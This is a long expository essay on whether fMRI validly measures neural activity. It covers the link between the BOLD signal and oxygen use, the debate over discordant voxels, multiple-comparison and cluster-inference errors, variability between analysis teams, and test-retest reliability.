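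Imaging researchers can instead ask which assumptions two methods share. fMRI relies on magnetism and PET on radioactivity, so when their scans of blood flow agree, that is good evidence that blood flow changed. But both methods depend on neurovascular coupling. If the vessels in some region responded half as strongly as elsewhere to the same neural activity, both methods would agree in underestimating the activity there. Hacking's argument from coincidence, which Aktunc applied to imaging, therefore supports a claim only if the methods do not share the assumption in doubt. Electrodes can test the coupling because they do not depend on blood vessels. But if the electrode study and the scan use the same memory task, they share the assumption that the task involves the intended process. Testing that assumption requires a different task, such as those with pictures and faces that counted against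 HERA.

Adjusting proxies to match one another can make shared errors harder to find. Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, describes how some researchers who study ancient climates neither calibrate their proxies against one another nor combine them statistically, and argues that this can be beneficial. Similarly, once imaging researchers have tuned one measure to match another, later agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is valid.

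A measure can also appear valid because the researchers' method determines what they count as success. Devereaux (2026) calls this endogenous validation, and discusses attempts to measure the psychology of people in the past by scoring the texts they left behind. The steps that turn a text into a score also limit the evidence for judging whether the score is right. Devereaux argues that strong claims of measurement need credible conditions under which they could turn out to be false. An imaging laboratory could meet this demand by stating before a study what would count against its measure. For example, a laboratory that used the amygdala signal to measure fear could predict that delightful surprises would raise the signal much less than frightening pictures, and give up the measure if both raised it equally.

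## Whether the blood-oxygen signal follows neural activity

Recording from an electrode while the scanner runs is the most direct way to check the BOLD signal against neural activity. For years this was impractical because the scanner's changing magnetic fields induce voltages in the wire that are much larger than those from neurons. Logothetis and colleagues solved the problem in monkeys and published the results in *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal* (2001).

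### What electrodes show

Logothetis and colleagues showed moving checkerboard patterns to anaesthetised monkeys in a 4.7-tesla scanner and recorded from the visual cortex. The fast part of an electrode's voltage, called multi-unit activity, reflects firing, and the slow part, called the local field potential, mostly reflects input and exchanges among nearby cells. Both rose along with the blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal, but the field potential predicted it slightly better, accounting for about 52% of its variation compared with 45% for multi-unit activity. At some sites the cells fired briefly when the pattern appeared and then stopped responding, while the field potential and the BOLD signal stayed high. They concluded that the BOLD signal reflects an area's input and local processing more than its output to other areas.

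People who regard imaging as observation can point out that the signal did follow what neurons in that spot were doing. But the result also supports Roskies's warning that input too weak to make neurons fire might still increase the signal. It is unclear how often this happens. *Repetition suppression*, a review of a method for studying what groups of neurons represent, argues that it may matter little, because most of the input to a patch of cortex comes from neurons one or two millimetres away. In a voxel three millimetres across, much of the input to some cells is therefore the output of other cells in the same voxel.

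The recordings left the role of inhibition unclear because a field potential does not cleanly separate excitatory from inhibitory input. Epp and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated inhibitory neurons with light, which can reduce activity in the surrounding cortex while increasing its blood flow. In another experiment they cite, stimulating astrocytes, which are not neurons, produced a BOLD response without changing neuronal activity. The signal can therefore rise without extra firing, though neither experiment shows how often this happens during ordinary tasks.

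Falls in the signal are harder to explain than rises. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes two rival explanations. The first is that inhibition narrows the blood vessels and sometimes reduces firing. The second is that neurons become so much more active, as in a seizure, that they use oxygen faster than the blood supplies it. A fall in the signal could therefore mean that neural activity has decreased or that it has greatly increased.

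Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*, tested this in two people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures, and some carried wires fine enough to record single neurons. In one patient, the wires were in the outer part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, where faces raise the BOLD signal more than objects do. In the other patient, they were in the inner part, where faces produce a lower signal than objects. The patients watched six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face, so a neuron that responded differently to faces would change its firing 1.2 times a second.

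In the outer part, 40 of the 45 face-selective neurons fired more for faces. In the inner part, 95 of 99 fired less. Of those 95, 34 showed no general response to the stream of pictures, so faces seem to have pushed their firing below its resting rate. The BOLD signal therefore changed in the same direction as the firing in both places. The study has one site per patient, in opposite hemispheres, and the scans took place months after the recordings. It supports the usual interpretation of a fall in signal for faces in the fusiform gyrus, but provides little evidence about other regions and tasks.

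Two animal studies suggest that the blood-oxygen signal does not always follow local neuronal activity. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* describes a microscope that works inside a scanner and records many identified neurons in awake mice. Neurons close to blood vessels often became less active as the local BOLD signal rose, while neurons farther away varied more and often became more active. A few neurons near an electrode may therefore be a poor sample of the voxel. In 2009, Sirotin and Das reported that blood signals arose in monkeys' visual cortex in anticipation of a visual task, and that local neuronal activity did not predict these signals.

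### A formula for the signal

Electrodes can reach only a few places in a few people. To test the whole cortex, researchers usually measure oxygen use instead, since neuronal activity accounts for most of the brain's energy consumption. They then need to know what BOLD signal to expect for given changes in blood flow and oxygen use. Davis and colleagues proposed a formula in 1998:

BOLD change = M × [1 − r^b × f^(a − b)]

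Here r is oxygen use divided by its baseline value, and f is blood flow divided by its baseline value. The formula follows from a few assumptions:

1. By Fick's principle, the concentration of deoxyhaemoglobin in the veins changes in proportion to r/f.
2. When flow increases, the vessels widen, and blood volume changes by a factor of f^a.
3. The fading caused by deoxyhaemoglobin is proportional to blood volume multiplied by the concentration raised to the power b, which depends on the anatomy of the small vessels.
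4. The fading therefore changes by a factor of f^a × (r/f)^b, which equals r^b × f^(a − b).

M is the largest possible rise in signal, which would occur if all the deoxyhaemoglobin disappeared. Researchers originally estimated it by having people breathe carbon dioxide, which raises blood flow and is assumed to leave oxygen use unchanged. With a = 0.38 and b = 1.5, for example, a 40% rise in flow removes 31% of the fading. If the signal rose by 3.5%, M would be 3.5 ÷ 0.31, or about 11%.

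Epp and colleagues found M without using carbon dioxide, by multiplying the 30 milliseconds between pulse and measurement by the rate at which venous blood makes the signal fade. Their average rate for grey matter was 5.3 per second, and they took 70% of the blood to be venous, which gives 0.030 × 5.3 × 0.7, or about 11.1%, close to the 11.2% average they report. They estimated a = 0.38 by fitting their data on blood volume and flow. The traditional value of b is 1.5, although recent studies often use 1.3.

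Two of their results show how the formula works. In the regions where arithmetic raised the signal, flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%:

11.2% × [1 − 1.031^1.5 × 1.065^(−1.12)] = 11.2% × (1 − 0.976) = +0.27%

Another set of voxels darkened during arithmetic. There, flow fell by 0.47%, but oxygen use rose by 1.68%:

11.2% × [1 − 1.0168^1.5 × 0.9953^(−1.12)] = 11.2% × (1 − 1.031) = −0.34%

The measured changes were +0.37% and −0.29%, so the formula gets both signs right and both sizes roughly right. Tissue used more oxygen in both cases, but the image brightened in the first and darkened in the second because blood flow outpaced oxygen demand only in the first.

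The choice of constants affects the size of the predicted change more than its sign. With M = 5.5%, a = 0.23 and b = 1.3, which Epp and colleagues take from recent calibration studies, the same two cases give about +0.15% and −0.15%. With a = 0.38 and b = 1.5, a small rise in oxygen use is accompanied by a stronger signal only if blood flow rises by more than 1.34 times as much. If oxygen use rose by 5% and flow by 6%, the signal would fall by about 0.09%. PET studies found ratios well above 1.34 in sensory areas, so the usual interpretation is safe there. It is not yet settled whether the ratio is as high elsewhere.

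### The finding that 40% of voxels go the wrong way

Epp and colleagues tried to answer it for the whole cortex. During the arithmetic and letter tasks they measured the separate ingredients of oxygen use as well as the BOLD signal:

- For blood flow, they magnetically labelled the water in arterial blood before it reached the brain and measured how much of it arrived.
- For blood volume, they injected a contrast agent containing gadolinium.
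- For deoxyhaemoglobin, they measured the signal's fading in two ways, one of which cancels the effect of an uneven field, and took the difference.

Dividing deoxyhaemoglobin by blood volume and correcting for each person's red blood cells gives the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracts. Fick's principle then gives the tissue's oxygen use.

On average, where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased about twice as much as oxygen use, as expected. But in the regions where the signal fell during arithmetic, neither flow nor oxygen use changed significantly, which was not expected, even though the fall was 70% as large as the rise elsewhere. When Epp and colleagues divided these regions into nine clusters, they found that oxygen use fell significantly in none of them and rose in two, both in a network that includes the auditory cortex.

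The method probably doesn't have a permanent fault in those voxels, because it gave the expected results in many of them during another task. Thirty of the participants also recalled events from their own lives in response to cue words. Remembering such events raises the signal in much of the default mode network, a set of regions where the signal usually falls when people concentrate on an outside task. Many voxels therefore showed a rise during remembering and a fall during arithmetic. When the signal rose, blood flow increased by 5.9% and oxygen use by 3.5%, as the usual interpretation requires. When the signal fell in the same voxels, flow barely changed and oxygen use rose slightly, as in the second case above.

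Epp and colleagues then compared the direction of the BOLD change with that of the change in oxygen use in every voxel with a significant BOLD response. They called a voxel discordant if the two changes went in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Discordant share of rises | Discordant share of falls |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and letters | 31% | 66% |
| Arithmetic and rest | 36% | 52% |
| Remembering and letters | 12% | 54% |

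The headline figure of about 40% comes from combining tasks. Of all grey-matter voxels, 22% were discordant, 32% were concordant, and the rest did not respond, so discordant voxels made up 22/54 of the responding voxels. They were spread across the cortex and were as common among strong BOLD responses as among weak ones, so a stricter threshold would not remove them.

The proposed explanation is that discordant voxels have spare oxygen in their blood. At baseline they extracted about 6% less of it than concordant voxels did, so when demand rose they could extract more from the same blood instead of relying on extra flow. Two outside data sets were consistent with this explanation, showing slightly less deoxyhaemoglobin and denser veins in the same places.

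The scans for flow and oxygen took about six minutes per task, while the BOLD blocks lasted 30 seconds, so people might have tired or adapted during the longer scans. In 18 other volunteers, however, the BOLD signal stayed steady through three-minute blocks. The flow scan also used larger voxels than the BOLD scan, which could have mixed different kinds of tissue. Epp and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on ten people with matching voxels, and 40% of the rises and 40% of the falls were discordant. This support is weakened because, according to their supplementary results, the overall effect of arithmetic on oxygen use in those ten people did not reach significance (p = 0.05), so the direction of change in any single voxel was very uncertain.

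If the finding is right, it weakens the view that imaging is observation through an instrument, at least when it is used to observe neural activity. Shapere's criterion requires information to reach the receptor without interference, and here the local blood supply would interfere by determining whether greater oxygen use made the image brighter or darker. The finding would support Roskies's argument that nobody has a clear account of which differences in the brain would leave an image unchanged. Coltheart and Page's position doesn't depend on it, since they doubt that even a perfect record of neural activity would let us choose between psychological theories.

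### How noise can reverse a sign

Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, argue that most of the discordance comes from noisy estimates of oxygen use. Epp and colleagues had sorted voxels by whether the group's typical change in oxygen use was positive or negative, without considering how certain that direction was. In an example from Goltermann and colleagues, a voxel where the BOLD signal rises by 0.5% and oxygen use falls by 5% on average counts as discordant, even if estimates of the change in oxygen use for individual people range from −50% to +40%.

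Suppose that oxygen use in a voxel truly rises by 0.5%, and that the group average has a standard error of 2%. The true effect is a quarter of its standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average will come out negative whenever the error is below −0.25 standard errors, which happens 40% of the time. The chance of getting the wrong sign depends only on this ratio:

| True effect ÷ standard error | Chance of the wrong sign |
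|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |

A study could therefore find 40% of its voxels discordant even if the BOLD signal and oxygen use always changed in the same direction. Huth had shown this earlier in a simulation that used effect sizes from the study and moderate noise.

The argument works better for rises than for falls. If the true directions always matched, random noise should produce mismatches in less than half of the voxels, but Epp and colleagues found them in 66% of falls. Neighbouring voxels share some of their errors, so the mismatch rate in a single study could exceed half by chance. The rate exceeded half in all three comparisons, although these are not independent because they share participants and conditions. Something other than random noise, either real physiology or a systematic error, probably contributes to the mismatches in falls.

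Goltermann and colleagues reanalysed the arithmetic and letter data, which were complete for 38 people. They first reproduced the original result, with about 35% of responding voxels discordant. They then tested whether the two directions agreed in more or fewer people than chance would produce. Only 75 of the 19,190 voxels passed this test, 65 concordant and 10 discordant. The test is demanding because at least 81% of the participants had to show the same pattern.

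A second, less strict test asked whether the average change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero. In 77.2% of the voxels it did not, so Goltermann and colleagues left those voxels unclassified:

| BOLD response | Concordant | Discordant | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fall | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

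Among the voxels that could be classified where the signal rose, concordant ones outnumbered discordant ones by 65 to 1, which strongly supports the usual interpretation. Where the signal fell, about nine in ten classified voxels were discordant, which is evidence against that interpretation. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the evidence that a voxel with a rising signal may be using less oxygen, but largely leaves the doubt about falling signals. Goltermann and colleagues accept that falls are hard to interpret and note that earlier studies combining PET with fMRI had found the same thing.

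### What the reanalysis leaves open

eLife published two reviews alongside *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*. The editors called the case convincing, but the first reviewer objected that it treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A non-significant change in oxygen use might mean that there was no change or that the study was too small to detect one. If blood flow rose in some voxels while oxygen use stayed the same, the image would still brighten. Those voxels would not be discordant, but they would not support the usual interpretation either, so the 73.6% of signal rises without a significant change in oxygen use cannot count as agreement.

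Goltermann and colleagues' figures also suggest that the unclassified voxels contain more than noise. In the responding voxels, the median ratio of the standard deviation to the average was 3.72 for the change in oxygen use, compared with 1.63 for the BOLD signal. With 38 people, a ratio of 3.72 means the average is about 1.7 standard errors from zero (√38 ÷ 3.72). If oxygen use had not changed anywhere, the typical distance would be about 0.7 standard errors. Most voxels are too close to zero to classify with confidence, but the typical one probably reflects a real change or a consistent error.

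The second reviewer suggested that the reanalysis may have made the estimates noisier. Epp and colleagues had calculated oxygen use in a way meant to stop errors from building up, but the reanalysis used a different calculation, which might account for part of the 77.2%. Goltermann and colleagues also used a simpler statistical method to select responding voxels, which may have changed how many discordant ones they found.

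The first reviewer mentions doubts about the original study's model of oxygen use and its selection of voxels, and lists a 2026 commentary by Chen and colleagues in *Nature Neuroscience* among the first published responses. The reviewer also cites work that traced apparent falls in oxygen use, in voxels with a rising signal, to large veins. If that explanation applies here, the few discordant rises that remain after the reanalysis may reflect large veins more than neural activity.

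### The BOLD signal inside the oxygen estimate

A further difficulty is that the two quantities being compared were not measured independently. For the comparison of individual voxels, Epp and colleagues considered the direct measurements of fading too noisy. They kept the baseline measurement but calculated the change during arithmetic from the BOLD signal itself. In their methods, the relation is

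change in fading rate = −(BOLD change) ÷ (0.030 s × baseline rate)

At the average baseline fading rate of 5.3 per second, a 0.26% fall in the BOLD signal corresponds to a 1.6% rise in the fading rate. If blood volume stays the same, the estimate of oxygen extraction also rises by 1.6%. If the flow scan shows no change, Fick's principle then gives a 1.6% rise in oxygen use, and the voxel counts as discordant. It would count as concordant only if measured flow fell by more than 1.6%. For a 0.37% rise in the BOLD signal, measured flow would have to rise by more than about 2.4%.

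Their supplementary results suggest how much this matters. In the regions where the signal fell, oxygen use changed by 0% on average when calculated from direct measurements of fading, but rose by 1.7% when calculated from BOLD. The second figure is close to what the arithmetic above gives for a region where flow does not change.

This does not make the calculation wrong, because the tissue must be using more oxygen if flow stays the same while blood oxygenation drops. But the result depends heavily on whether the flow scan can detect small drops in flow. Two measures that share a source of error usually agree too well, but here an error in the BOLD signal makes them disagree. For example, if head movement falsely lowered the signal in a voxel, the estimate of oxygen use would go up. Epp and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the Davis formula and found 41% of rises and 65% of falls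 discordant. That formula also uses the BOLD signal as an input, so it is not an independent check.

The scan may have underestimated flow in voxels with a lot of arterial blood. The scanner took an image 1.8 seconds after labelling the blood, but the second reviewer suggests that in young adults the blood may arrive after 1 to 1.5 seconds. The contrast agent would also overestimate the relevant blood volume in these voxels, because it measures all the blood, whereas the BOLD signal comes mainly from veins and capillaries.

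Epp and colleagues found clear drops in blood flow of 5% or more at some points in the default mode network, in a pattern that matched an earlier PET study. This supports their method. But the areas of reduced flow were smaller than the areas where the BOLD signal fell. Either flow drops only in the smaller areas, or the methods miss weaker drops around them.

The safest conclusion is that a fall in the signal is poor evidence that a region was using less oxygen. Even with direct measurements of fading, Epp and colleagues found no significant drop in oxygen use in regions where the signal fell, and the reanalysis found few voxels with a significant drop. It is much less certain whether these regions were using more oxygen. These findings need not contradict the recordings from the fusiform gyrus, where firing did fall with the signal, because the tasks and regions were different and inhibition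 can use energy while it reduces firing.

### A measurement that could settle it

PET with radioactive oxygen can measure blood flow, blood volume and oxygen extraction without using the BOLD signal, and researchers regard it as the standard for measuring oxygen use. The decisive experiment would be to scan the same people with PET and fMRI as they did arithmetic and the letter task. If Epp and colleagues are right, oxygen use should rise in many of the voxels where the BOLD signal falls. If PET shows oxygen use falling there too, the discordance came from their MRI method. PET requires an on-site particle accelerator, three short-lived tracers and samples of arterial blood, which helps to explain why researchers developed the MRI method.

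The experiment would also need enough participants to detect a small rise in oxygen use. In the regions where the signal rose, people's changes in oxygen use had a standard deviation of about 6% of baseline. If they vary as much where the signal falls, a study of forty people would have a standard error of about 1%, so a true rise of 1.7% would often fail to reach significance. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about a hundred people with a method this variable. PET may be less noisy, but a PET study would also have to be large enough to detect a rise of that size.

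TUM (2025), the university where the research took place, suggests in a press release that future brain maps could show how much oxygen tissue consumes. Such maps would avoid the assumption that blood flow always outpaces demand, but they would not show neural activity directly, because excitation, inhibition and cells other than neurons all use energy. To test how oxygen use relates to neural activity, researchers would need to record from electrodes in the default mode network while patients did the same tasks. The dispute most supports the view that researchers must build up the validity of imaging as a measurement, because that view treats each of these links as a separate assumption to test. Goltermann and colleagues could check the original classification only because the data were open.

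### Attempts to image neurons directly with MRI

A scanner that detected neural activity without relying on blood would avoid most of these problems. Toi and colleagues reported doing this in their 2022 paper *In vivo direct imaging of neuronal activity at high temporospatial resolution*. They stimulated the whisker pads of anaesthetised mice with small electric pulses in a 9.4-tesla scanner. The scanner recorded one line of the image repeatedly after each pulse, then the next line after another set of pulses, and software assembled the lines into a series of images a few milliseconds apart. The signal seemed to rise first in the thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex, and then in the cortex, in step with the firing that electrodes recorded. The blood response takes seconds, so it could not have produced a peak that early.

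The method depends on nearly identical repetitions because each image combines lines from many pulses. The expected change is also very small, so the result is sensitive to how researchers select and average the trials.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing it. Hodono and colleagues tried the method on people in 2023 and saw some changes in the visual cortex, but these were no longer significant when the team examined larger regions or used stricter controls. In 2024 Choi and colleagues repeated the mouse experiment. The ordinary BOLD response to whisker stimulation appeared reliably, which showed that the animals' brains were responding. But averaging 1,050 trials from six mice produced a flat line where Toi and colleagues had reported a peak. Peaks did appear when they used only a few trials or left out trials that looked like outliers, but those peaks did not replicate.

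A flat average from a single laboratory cannot rule out a smaller effect, or one that depends on details of the original set-up. But the original peak is now weak evidence that MRI can detect firing directly, because selecting trials can produce a similar peak from noise. Before using the method to check the BOLD signal, researchers would have to reproduce the peak in an independent laboratory, with rules for excluding trials fixed in advance, and show that it disappears when a drug stops the neurons from firing.

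## Whether the statistical analysis produces a trustworthy map

The argument over oxygen use started from the red and blue regions on a map by Epp and colleagues. Another team might have marked different regions from the same recordings, because turning brightness readings into a map takes a long series of decisions. Anyone who regards imaging as observation through an instrument has to count the analysis software as part of that instrument, and needs some assurance that the software doesn't produce false regions.

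### Choices between the recordings and the map

Most analyses include these steps, although the details vary:

| Step | What the software does | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Motion correction | Shifts and rotates each picture of the brain to match a reference picture | Moving the picture back removes the effect of the movement |
| Filtering | Removes slow drifts, such as those lasting more than about two minutes | The task causes no changes that slow |
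| Smoothing | Replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it | Real effects are at least as wide as the area averaged |
| Response model | Predicts the signal from the timing of the task and a standard haemodynamic response | The response has much the same shape in every region and person |
| Threshold | Colours voxels or clusters that chance would rarely produce | The formula for chance results fits the noise in real scans |

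Some of these assumptions are only roughly true. Realigning an image does not undo the effect of head movement on how the signal fades. If a region's response peaks two or three seconds later than the standard response, the model fits badly and underestimates the effect.

There may be no correct amount of smoothing, because the best amount depends on how wide the effect is, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. A common choice is to average each voxel with its neighbours, using a bell-shaped weighting that is 8 millimetres wide at half its height. Suppose voxels are 3 millimetres across and the noise in each is independent. An effect confined to one voxel then shrinks to about 4% of its original size while the noise shrinks to about 12%, so the effect becomes harder to detect. An effect several centimetres wide keeps its full size and becomes about eight times easier to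 detect.

### Fifty false detections and a dead salmon

At a resolution of three millimetres, a scan of the whole brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and the usual analysis tests each one separately. Early studies commonly coloured a voxel if its p-value was below 0.001, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* recounts. That sounds strict, since a voxel with no effect has only one chance in a thousand of passing. But if nothing is happening anywhere in the brain, the expected number of coloured voxels is

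50,000 × 0.001 = 50

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead fish to show why brain imaging analyses should correct for the number of statistical tests. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, asked it what the people were feeling, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Using standard software and a threshold of p < 0.001, they found 16 significant voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. No voxels were significant after either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

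A search of that size should produce about eight false detections by chance. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because smoothing makes neighbouring voxels pass or fail the test together. False detections therefore come in clumps, and their number varies widely between scans.

One of the two corrections controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false detection in the whole search. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50,000 voxels and a 5% error rate, each voxel would have to reach p < 0.000001. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so there are fewer than 50,000 independent chances of error. The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among the coloured voxels. It misses fewer real effects, but some of the coloured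 voxels on a map will probably be false detections.

Every major analysis program already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found corrected results in 193 of 260 relevant *NeuroImage* articles from 2008, but in only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier survey in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

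### Tests on clusters of voxels

Strict correction of single voxels misses many real effects, so most researchers test clusters instead. They find every voxel that passes a provisional threshold, then keep only groups of touching voxels too large to be likely by chance. Noise may push a single voxel over the threshold, but it seldom pushes thirty neighbours over together. The probability of such a cluster depends on how much noise neighbouring voxels share, which the software has to estimate.

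Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the estimates of three popular programs, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of healthy people lying at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, for example for ten seconds in every twenty. Since nobody was doing a task, any activation had to be false. For each combination of settings, they drew a thousand random groups of 20 or 40 people and counted the analyses that produced at least one significant result. A sound method should produce one in 5% of analyses.

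Tests of single voxels met this standard, and were often stricter than they needed to be. But with a provisional threshold of p = 0.01, cluster tests gave a false result in up to 60% of analyses. An informal rule that many laboratories used, p < 0.001 with at least ten touching voxels, gave one in 50 to 90% of analyses in all but one of the software tools tested. (These rates do not apply to Epp and colleagues' map, which did not come from separate tests of each voxel.)

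Eklund and colleagues traced the failure to two false assumptions in the programs. The first was that the noise shared by two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so distant voxels share more noise than the programs account for, which makes large false clusters more common. This matters most with a low provisional threshold, which produces large clusters. The second assumption was that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain.

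*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) replied that cluster tests fail only when the provisional threshold is low, and that the theory behind them already predicted this. Eklund and colleagues' results mostly agree, although even at p = 0.001 the error rate was usually somewhat above 5%. The reply defends the theory better than common practice, because FSL's default was the more lenient threshold of p = 0.01. *Cluster failure* (Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, 2017), a commentary on Eklund and colleagues' study, added that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size that analysts choose when they align the brains to a template.

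A permutation test needs neither of the failed assumptions. To compare two groups, the software repeatedly shuffles people between them and records the largest cluster each time. The analyst accepts the real cluster only if it is larger than 95% of the recorded ones. This method produced false positives at the expected 5% rate when comparing two groups, but sometimes at a higher rate when testing a single group.

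Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) investigated why in *Cluster failure revisited*. In scans from one site, the made-up timetable often happened to match signal changes in a large vein at the top of the head. Because the vein is in the same place in everyone, the permutation test correctly detected a consistent signal across the group, which was then treated as activation even though it did not come from neurons. Eklund and colleagues restored the 5% rate by removing such signals with software trained on scans from that site and by testing for both rises and falls.

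### How many papers the error affected

The final version of the study appeared in 2016 with scans from a third site. Reimers (2016), in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*, quotes its abstract as reporting false-positive rates of up to 70% and questioning "the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That was roughly the number of all fMRI papers, and the press repeated it. Nichols regretted the figure and made a rough estimate of the real one, now included in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He multiplied the total by the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with a provisional threshold of 0.01 or looser:

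40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal at first declined to publish a correction because it changed the interpretation, not the facts, but later agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues used a narrower count of the literature and put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

The blog's figures also suggest that these thresholds may have become so common because many researchers kept their software's default. Of 68 studies that used FSL, 44 used a threshold of 0.01, its default. Of 298 that used SPM, 206 used its default of 0.001.

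Nichols used the same method to estimate that 13,000 papers had used no correction, a larger problem than the one in the headlines. These estimates don't mean that thousands of findings are false. A large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 would probably remain significant in a better analysis, but one that only just passed might not.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Sound methods can give different results from the same data. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. Each team used its usual methods to give a yes-or-no answer to nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

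Fifty-nine teams reported a significant result on one hypothesis, four did on each of three others, and between 15 and 26 did on each of the remaining five. Among researchers who bet on the results, those from the teams predicted that on average 60% of teams would report a significant result, and outsiders predicted 69%. The actual average was below a third.

The teams' maps agreed better before thresholding. Within the largest group of similar maps, the average correlation between two teams ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. After thresholding, the voxels that teams coloured hardly overlapped. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from turning a graded result into a yes or no, as Klein's objections to significance tests would suggest. But the answers still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and region boundaries to every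 team's map, so earlier steps must matter too. Smoother maps were more likely to give a significant result, and this smoothness came partly from steps other than deliberate smoothing, such as how teams modelled head movement.

On two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were roughly the reverse of most others. Four of those teams had used models that failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the brain's general response to the task. A second analyst could find and fix this error, unlike a difference of opinion about smoothing.

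A statistical combination of the teams' maps supported four of the nine hypotheses. For three of those four, most teams had answered no, so a majority vote would have been misleading. However, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses these maps, notes that this kind of analysis assumes every team's method is correct. Combining the maps also adds no new participants, so it cannot show whether other people's brains would respond the same way.

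Researchers still do not know exactly which choices cause most of the variation. To help find out, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, released the results of 24 typical analyses of data from the same 1,080 people.

### Repeat scans

A map of a group's average response can be reliable even if the individual scores are not. Suppose looking at pictures raises the signal in everyone's visual cortex by 0.9% to 1.1%. Every group will show the effect, but small measurement errors will change the ranking of individuals from one scan to the next. A researcher who wants to relate brain activity to anxiety or intelligence needs that ranking to be stable.

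The usual measure of this stability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 studies that scanned people more than once during a task, and found an average ICC of 0.397. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* gives values from about 0.13 to 0.37 across regions for one large project's social task, with scans months apart. An earlier review of 13 studies found a higher average of 0.50, which *The YOUth cohort study* cites alongside its own values of 0.44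 to 0.64.

Elliott and colleagues looked for features of a study that would explain the low values. Neither the type of task, its length nor the time between scans made a significant difference, according to *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation*. That study points to another possible cause, the subtraction of one task from another. The signal was fairly reliable in each condition separately, but the difference between judging oneself and judging other people was not. If two conditions vary equally between people, then

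reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between people's scores in the two conditions. If each condition has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at 0.7, the difference has a reliability of only 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 0.33. Subtraction removes what the conditions share, including most of the stable differences between people, but keeps the noise of both. Researchers who want to isolate a mental process therefore choose closely matched tasks, and the closer the match, the less reliably the result distinguishes one person from another.

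Unreliable measures also make real relationships look weaker. The standard formula for this attenuation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of test)

If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between the trait and brain activity has an expected observed value of 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. A study needs about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but nearly 100 for one of 0.28. Even if the trait and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.57.

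### Selecting voxels and measuring them on the same data

Edward Vul and colleagues noticed in 2009 that many studies of emotion, personality and social cognition reported correlations higher than this ceiling should allow. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* describes how many of the studies first searched the brain for voxels whose signal correlated strongly with a personality score, then reported the average correlation in only those voxels. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* explains that the selection was not independent of the result, a problem methodologists call circular analysis.

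Suppose a laboratory scans 20 people, and no voxel has any real relationship with their anxiety scores. To pass a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation must be above 0.68 or below -0.68. About 50 of 50,000 voxels will pass by chance. The positive correlations among them will average more than 0.68, although the true correlation is zero.

Correcting for the number of tests makes it more likely that a relationship that passes is real, but it does not remove the exaggeration. With the Bonferroni threshold from before, a correlation would have to exceed 0.86 to pass, so any that did would look even stronger. Barrett's advice to select voxels in one group of people and test them in another also prevents this exaggeration. The test in the second group may show that the relationship is real but much weaker.

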